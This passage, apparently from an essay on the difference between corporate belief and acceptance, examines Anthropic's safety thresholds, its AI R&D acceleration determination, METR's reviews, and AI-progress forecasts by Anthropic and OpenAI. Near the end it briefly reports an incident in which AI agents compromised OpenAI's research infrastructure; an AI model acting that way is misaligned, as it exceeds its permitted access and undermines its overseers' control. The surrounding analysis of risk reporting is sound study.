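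Anthropic has kept the safeguards, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026, commits the company to "maintain or improve on" them for models that can significantly help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons. The policy has a higher threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. According to gentic.news, Anthropic concluded that its later model Mythos 5 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one, and added protections for both. If that is right, Mythos 5 is closer than Opus 4 to the trial lawyer's case, because Anthropic judged that the model had not passed the higher threshold but took precautions against that danger anyway.

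An article on the brokerage site Webull describes the company's August 2026 risk report differently, with Anthropic "acting as though" its models have crossed a threshold for helping people obtain chemical or biological weapons. The two accounts may concern different thresholds. If they concern the same one, they disagree about whether Anthropic has said that its models crossed it or is only acting as though they had.

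Webull also reports a case in which caution affected what the company said as well as what it did. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It told readers that its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but that it chose the more conservative rating because it was uncertain. A rating states how large a risk is, so Anthropic could have been presenting something it only accepted as a finding. It could also have believed the new rating, because someone who has come to trust her own arguments less should think the risk is higher than they imply.

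### Acting on a 20% chance

Some invented numbers show why a company might treat a threshold as passed while thinking that it probably has not been. Suppose the stronger safeguards cost 1 and work perfectly. Releasing a model without them costs 20 if the model has passed the threshold, and nothing if it hasn't. If p is the probability that the model has passed, going without safeguards costs 20 × p on average. The safeguards are worth having when

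20 × p > 1, or p > 5%.

| Invented probability that the model has passed | Average cost without safeguards | Cost with safeguards | Cheaper choice | Should the company believe that the model has passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 | No safeguards | No |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | Equal | No |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | Safeguards | No |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | Safeguards | No, it should suspend judgement |
| 95% | 19 | 1 | Safeguards | Yes |

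A company that sees a 20% chance that its model has passed the threshold should use the safeguards and, if asked, say that the model probably hasn't passed it. Anthropic gave no probability when it announced its decision on Opus 4, but its wording is consistent with any probability from the third row to the fourth.

Real safeguards don't work perfectly, and Anthropic wrote that its first version almost certainly would not. If they prevented only half the harm, they would save 10 × p on average and be worth using when p is above 10%, instead of 5%. A company that puts p at 20% should still use them.

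On the same numbers, Anthropic might never have reason to reach a verdict on Opus 4. Once the safeguards are in place, a perfect test could save the company only the cost of safeguards that turned out to be unnecessary. If there is a 20% chance that they are needed, the test has an 80% chance of saving 1, so it is worth at most 0.8. If it costs more than that, the company does better to keep the safeguards and skip the test. Others might still want the answer. A government deciding how much to spend on defences against biological weapons needs to know how likely it is that novices can now get this kind of help, and it can't work that out from the premise Anthropic used to choose its safeguards.

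A company that believes there is a 20% chance that a model has passed a threshold can compare the consequences of its options and act without accepting that the model has passed. Engel makes a similar point about the woman budgeting for her house. But under Anthropic's rule, once the company was acting as though a model had passed one threshold, it also had to check whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The people doing that work could start from the premise that the model had passed the first threshold, without asking how likely that was.

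### A threshold met by expectation

About eighteen months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic did nearly the reverse. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for the company's share offering. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic added to the prospectus that it had "made a determination" that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

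Version 3.4 of the policy gives two ways to meet this threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think its newest released model is close to this. The second is for the pace of progress to double. The company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

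Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows ninefold (3 × 3). Over two such years it grows 81-fold (9 × 9), so a company would have to achieve roughly an 81-fold increase in one year.

The company's statements about this threshold changed quickly in the weeks before its shares went on sale:

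| Date in 2026 | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original prospectus | A warning that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | An admission that this had happened before, and a statement that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | Two reports by METR | An outside estimate that progress had roughly doubled |
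| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | A judgement that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The determination that the company had met it |

As Zinner points out, the last two entries can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI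 in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it. Zinner notes that the redacted material includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the company's determination depends on.

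### "Less than two"

METR's other document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), revisited what Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR's main complaint was about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more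 informative than "less than two".

The public sentence may well have expressed a belief. Someone who thinks the true figure is probably a little under two can sincerely write "not yet", and Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned the same way about July. But readers of the public version would have thought the company was further from the threshold, and more certain of its position, than it was. The consistency test therefore has to cover how confident a company sounds as well as what it claims.

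Under the 2025 rule, the private report would probably have been enough to make the company act, because a company that finds it plausible that it has passed a threshold can hardly show that it is far enough below it. Version 3.4 instead counts this threshold as met if the company "determine[s]" that the conditions hold. It also requires risk reports to discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, an opinion the company did not need to have for the older policy to protect people from a dangerous model.

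Anthropic also changed the definition of the threshold it had to judge, in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. This made the threshold harder to meet, so the change does not explain why the company reached it in November.

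By then at least one outsider thought the company had waited too long. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote on November 6 that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she said the opinion was her own.

### Belief, acceptance or both

A rejectionist can say that in both cases Anthropic accepted claims rather than believed them. When choosing safeguards for Opus 4, it accepted that the model had passed a threshold, but it declined to accept the same claim for its public statements. To inform investors, it accepted in its prospectus that its research was about to accelerate. On this view, the company used different premises for different purposes and did not have to believe any of them.

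The obvious reply is that a group that can distinguish acting on a claim from asserting it seems able to do both. In 2025 Anthropic acted on a claim that it openly declined to assert. If groups could only act on claims, it would be hard to say what the company was holding back when it declined.

This reply needs more support, because a lawyer can also treat two claims differently without believing either. She might assume for the sake of argument that her client was at the scene, while submitting to the court that he was at home. But she does not wait for evidence that her submission is true before making it. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and would use the result to decide whether to keep the safeguards. If Anthropic held back from saying that the threshold had been passed because it was waiting for evidence, it treated assertion as answerable to evidence, as belief is.

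The prospectus is harder to interpret. METR's findings appeared between the "may imminently meet" wording and the "have met" wording, so evidence may have prompted the change. But the company was also offering shares worth between about $58 billion and $64 billion, on the figures in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company selling shares has a reason to disclose a risk early, since investors may sue if it doesn't, and a claim of rapid progress may also attract buyers.

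Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, which counts against reading the statement as a mere premise for action. It asserted the claim before deciding everything it would do about it, whereas with Opus 4 it had acted before deciding whether the claim was true. The policy already contains plans for this situation, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats. But it requires outside review of heavily redacted risk reports when they cover a *model* that has crossed the threshold, and the determination was not about any current model.

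The policy's wording is also a problem for the rejectionist. One way for the company to satisfy the condition about the pace of progress is to expect a doubling, and expecting something normally means believing that it will happen. If the company can accept but not believe that progress will double, and can accept it whenever this suits its goals, then it can choose whether to meet its own safety threshold. A rejectionist could answer that the company should accept such a forecast only on good evidence. That would make the threshold useful again, but it would also make the company's acceptance work very much like a belief.

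The statement probably expresses both a belief and an acceptance. The expectation that future models will bring a doubling is a belief, if the people who made the determination thought the forecasts showed this. The determination is more like an umpire's call that a ball is out, which the umpire normally believes but which is also a ruling the players have to act on. The company decided to count the threshold as met for the purposes of its policy, and it could choose when to do so.

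Future models should make it easier to tell whether the company believed that progress would double or only wanted to be careful. If the models arrive and progress has not doubled, a company that believed the prediction should say that it was wrong, whereas one that was only being careful could leave the determination in place. But Zinner points out that the prospectus does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Without a date, the company can always say that the doubling is still to come.

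## Company forecasts and target dates for AI progress

Anthropic's older forecast, from March 2025, was that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that had begun by December 2026. The company cited an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei for this forecast, but the essay is more cautious.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take "much longer". He then put the question aside "for the purposes of this essay" and assumed that it would come reasonably soon. He needed a premise like this because he was writing about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. So he stated the opinion that an early date was possible, and accepted the stronger assumption for the sake of the essay. Neither means that he expected powerful AI by early 2027.

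The company may have had a later statement in mind. Glenn Lockwood, who collects AI forecasts on his website, notes that Amodei repeated the 2026–2027 timeframe in January 2025, in a piece about export controls. If Amodei had grown more confident by then, the web page was right about his opinion but cited the wrong essay. Even so, nobody seems to have checked the forecast against the essay before publishing it in the company's name, though people trying hard to get the date right probably would have.

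Anthropic's formal submission to the government contains two forecasts. One is hedged with "could emerge as soon as" and extends the period to the end of 2027. In the other, on the first page, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning by January 2029.

| Date | Document | Wording | Does it make powerful AI by early 2027 more likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
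| October 2024 | Amodei's essay | "could come as early as 2026" | No |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's web page | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Yes |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | No |
| March 2025 | The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | No, but it is very confident about January 2029 |

Someone could believe everything in the table except the second row. A person who sees a 25% chance of powerful AI by early 2027 and an 80% chance by January 2029 could sincerely have written the essay and, with a little exaggeration, the submission, but not the "we expect" in the second row.

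### Two people with early dates

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt examined Anthropic's forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. As far as he knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date. He knew of only two people there who expected powerful AI that soon, Amodei and fellow co-founder Jack Clark, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that something like the forecast was still the company's view.

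Greenblatt wrote about what "Anthropic thinks", while acknowledging in a footnote that the company is not a single entity with coherent beliefs. He considered this wording reasonable because Anthropic publishes official predictions and Dario Amodei, who leads the company, "does himself have beliefs". He added that readers who objected could replace "Anthropic" with "Dario".

If Greenblatt was right that hardly anyone at Anthropic held the view it published, the forecast was close to a divergence case, and on the summative account the company did not believe it. But Greenblatt was reporting only the people he knew of and had not surveyed the staff. The two exceptions were also senior enough that they may have been among the operative members, who settled the forecast. If they were, Lackey could say that the company believed the forecast even if most employees did not, provided that the two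 made up a significant percentage of the operative members and had compatible grounds.

Gilbert would ask whether someone with the authority to commit the company had stated the forecast on its behalf. Clark's confirmation suggests that someone had, because he treated the date as the company's view and not just his own. The content of that commitment is less clear. An employee who told a conference in 2025 that powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027 would have contradicted the web page but not the submission. If colleagues had rebuked her by citing the web page, she could have cited the submission in her defense.

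Greenblatt's suggestion about replacing "Anthropic" with "Dario" gives a third reading, that the forecast was one man's belief stated in the company's name. One test is to imagine that Amodei had changed his mind in the summer of 2025. If the company would have removed the date from its documents at once, without discussing new evidence, the belief was probably only his. If his colleagues would have asked him to explain himself, or kept using the date, the company had a view of its own.

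Anthropic could also have maintained the forecast for policy purposes. It was asking the government for tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI companies and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2027, and an early date makes such requests more urgent. The phrase "during this Administration" also looks chosen for its readers, since officials care about what will happen while they are in office. However, the company put its boldest claim about early 2027 on its website and a weaker one in the document it sent to the officials it was trying to persuade. At least one of the policies also does not depend on the date, since Amodei wrote in a footnote to a later essay that he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were substantially further away.

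A missing set of predictions is better evidence that the company only accepted the date. Greenblatt points out that anyone who gives powerful AI even odds by March 2027 should also expect a good deal to happen before then. Since Anthropic had published almost nothing about this, he worked out a schedule himself, by compressing the timeline of a well-known scenario called AI 2027. In his version, AI systems usually succeed by March 2026 at engineering tasks that take a person a day, by June at tasks that take two weeks, and by September at tasks that take many months. By December they can do virtually all of an AI company's research engineering. People who believe a forecast can normally supply a schedule like this, because they have some idea of how the world gets from here to there. People who have only adopted a date for planning may never have needed one. (A company might also keep its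 schedule from competitors.)

In March 2025, Amodei made one intermediate prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thought this had not come true by Amodei's deadline. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products. A prediction that specific is easy to get embarrassingly wrong, so making it is some evidence that Amodei believed what he said about the pace of progress.

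Greenblatt himself put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He proposed counting the forecast as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot do AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs with virtually no human help. He also asked the forecast's proponents to admit the error if that happened. Their response will be a good test of whether they believed the forecast or only accepted it for planning, because a planning date can pass without anyone having been wrong.

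### What the company's leaders said in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further out. He presented this as a repetition of what he had written in 2024. The interval was about the same, but fifteen months had passed, so the earliest plausible date had moved from 2026 to 2027. Someone who believed the original date might revise it this way as it approached, but so might someone who keeps "one or two years" as a standing premise because that interval is useful for a warning.

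The rest of the passage makes it more likely that Amodei believed his forecast rather than only accepting it. He gave reasons, including a decade of steady improvement and the fact that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code. He also wrote, "I can feel the pace of progress, and the clock ticking down", which would count as evidence of belief even on Cohen's view that belief requires a feeling. But he then used the opinion as a premise, writing that he would "assume that this intuition is at least somewhat correct", by which he meant that there was a decent chance of powerful AI within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next few.

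Amodei both believed something and accepted it for the length of an essay, and he told readers how strong a claim he was relying on. Axios dropped that qualification and attributed the warning to his "strong belief" about what would happen within a year or two. Someone may have written the company's web page in a similar way, by summarizing a hedged essay in a single confident sentence.

In *Automating AI Research*, published in his personal newsletter in May 2026, Clark (2026) gave a probability of about 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to train its own successor with no human involved. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. He wrote that he had come to this view "reluctantly" and had found himself persuaded, which is how people describe a belief they did not choose. His evidence included a test in which models try to make a small training program run faster.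 Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. His main reason for doubt was that AI had not yet shown much of the creativity that research sometimes requires.

Clark's numbers are hard to reconcile with the March 2025 forecast. Powerful AI is supposed to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and to run in millions of copies, so it should be able to train its own successor. Greenblatt treats that ability as part of what the term means. If he is right, powerful AI cannot be more likely by a given date than automated AI research. Clark gave automated research only a 30% chance by the end of 2027, so his probability for powerful AI by early 2027 should have been below 30%. Clark, one of the two people Greenblatt had named, therefore either no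 longer expected powerful AI by early 2027 or had only ever held that it was possible.

The other was down to "a decent chance" by about January 2028. If nobody in charge still expected powerful AI by early 2027, Lackey would have to say that Anthropic had stopped believing it would come by then. On Gilbert's account, however, private changes of mind do not end a joint commitment, so Anthropic would still believe what it wrote in March 2025 unless it had withdrawn the forecast. That result is odd, but it explains why an outsider could fairly ask the company to defend the forecast or retract it.

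The same week, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column described a new research agenda from the Anthropic Institute, which Clark heads. The agenda, an official document, reported early signs that AI was speeding up AI research. It also raised the question of how to hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems suddenly start improving extremely fast. As Axios describes it, the date comes from Clark rather than the agenda. Axios remarked that companies don't draw up fire drills for problems they think are decades away, but schools hold fire drills every year without expecting a fire. The drill shows that the institute takes the possibility seriously, and it would make sense even if Clark's 60% were 10%. Axios also called the announcement partly a "positioning play" by a company that has built its brand on responsibility.

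The March 2025 forecast may still come true. Greenblatt's doubts rested largely on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. He expected the trend to reach 16 hours by the end of 2026, but Clark reported that it had reached about 12 hours by early May. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

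### OpenAI's dated goals

OpenAI has published target dates instead of a forecast. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He called these "internal goals and goal timelines". Greenblatt quotes him as saying of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", but that "this is how we currently think" and how the company plans and organizes.

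A journalist at The Information described this as a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expects, while Greenblatt found it unclear how much it was a prediction and how much just an ambitious goal. Pachocki's words support both readings. "How we currently think" sounds like belief, but a date that guides a company's plans even though it may be quite wrong is close to a textbook case of acceptance.

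A goal also differs from both because the company can help make it come true. When a builder tells a family that their house will be ready by May, he is partly predicting and partly promising to work towards that date. If he falls behind, he can revise the date or hire more people. A company that misses a target therefore hasn't necessarily believed anything false. But goals still involve some belief, since it would be pointless to organize a company around a date that everyone there thought impossible. OpenAI did organize itself around these goals. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported in March that the company had made the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years.

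The first target date arrived in September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that, "under human direction", can handle clearly specified research tasks, including ones that would take a skilled person a few days. This broadly matches the standard Heaven had reported six months earlier, so OpenAI does not seem to have lowered the standard at the last moment. However, the definition does not specify how often the system must succeed, and OpenAI set and marked the test itself.

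The company's own data show how agents work "under human direction". By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. But in the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on November 18. Udinmwen (2026) reports its main figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for users).

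These figures don't contradict the September announcement, since an intern might need help with half of her assignments, but they show how much the announcement depends on the word "intern". They also fall well short of the schedule Greenblatt worked out for Anthropic, in which AI would, by September, usually complete engineering tasks that take a person many months. The comparison is rough because the companies' models and the tasks differ.

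The second date is more revealing, because OpenAI has kept it despite reasons to expect delay. In July 2026, after an incident in which agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In September it promised to slow or stop development again if the risks became unacceptable, and wrote that it did not yet know how to reach fully self-improving systems safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn 2026) reports that, at the same time, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. If March 2028 were a forecast, it should allow for the chance of such a slowdown or such rules, but a goal doesn't have to, because it can mean "by March 2028, if we can do it safely". OpenAI wrote only that it was "making strong progress" towards the date, which doesn't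 rule out being late.

### What an outsider may infer

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful AI will arrive by a certain date. Then an AI company announces that it expects powerful AI by that date. How much should she change her estimate?

It depends on how much likelier the company was to make the announcement if powerful AI really is coming by then than if it isn't. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and the calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. She multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability:

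new odds = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

new probability = 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) = 43%

Suppose a reader gives a company's forecast a 20% chance of being true before the company announces it. If the company is three times as likely to announce a true forecast as a false one, the announcement raises her estimate to about 43%. If it is only 1.1 times as likely, her estimate rises only to about 22%.

The invented figures below show where such ratios could come from.

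| Why the company announces the date | Chance of the announcement if the date is right | Chance of the announcement if it is wrong | Ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It believes the date because of its evidence. | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| It plans for the date because it sees at least a 10% chance. | 90% | 45% | 2 | 33% |
| It accepts the date because urgency helps its lobbying. | 66% | 60% | 1.1 | 22% |

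The first company gets the highest ratio because its view depends on evidence, including results from tests of unreleased models, which the outsider can't see. If those tests had gone badly, it would probably have announced something else. The third company would have announced nearly the same thing whatever the results. Its ratio is slightly above 1 only because lobbyists also hesitate to name a date that will soon look wrong.

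The second company only accepts the date, but outsiders can still learn from its announcement, because its choice of premise depends on what it believes about the odds, as it does for Engel's man who counts on rain and takes his umbrella. They learn that people who have seen the unreleased models put the chance at 10% or more. They learn more if the company has a lot to lose by acting on the premise. A company that reorganizes its research around a date, as OpenAI did, loses a good deal if the date was hopeless, while one that only mentions the date in a policy submission risks almost nothing.

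Silence can also be informative. The first company had a 40% chance of keeping quiet if the date was right and an 80% chance if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio for silence is therefore 0.5, which lowers the outsider's probability that the date is right from 20% to about 11%. So when a company that believes its forecasts stops repeating one, she should treat that as some evidence against the forecast.

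A forecast can be sincere and still be weak evidence. Clark's essay seems entirely sincere, but he based it mainly on public information, so an outsider who has already read the same papers and benchmarks learns little from it except how he weighs them. People who expect powerful AI soon are also more likely to found AI companies. If Amodei would have expected an early date in almost any world in which he was running Anthropic, his forecast is weak evidence that powerful AI will arrive early, even if he honestly believes it.

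The outsider should also avoid counting one opinion several times. Suppose she hears the same date from Amodei, Anthropic and Clark, and gives each statement a likelihood ratio of 3. If she treats the statements as independent, her odds become 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, and her probability rises from 20% to 87%. But if the company took the date from Amodei, and Clark was only confirming what the company had published, she has heard one opinion three times. She should then apply the ratio only once, which gives 43%.
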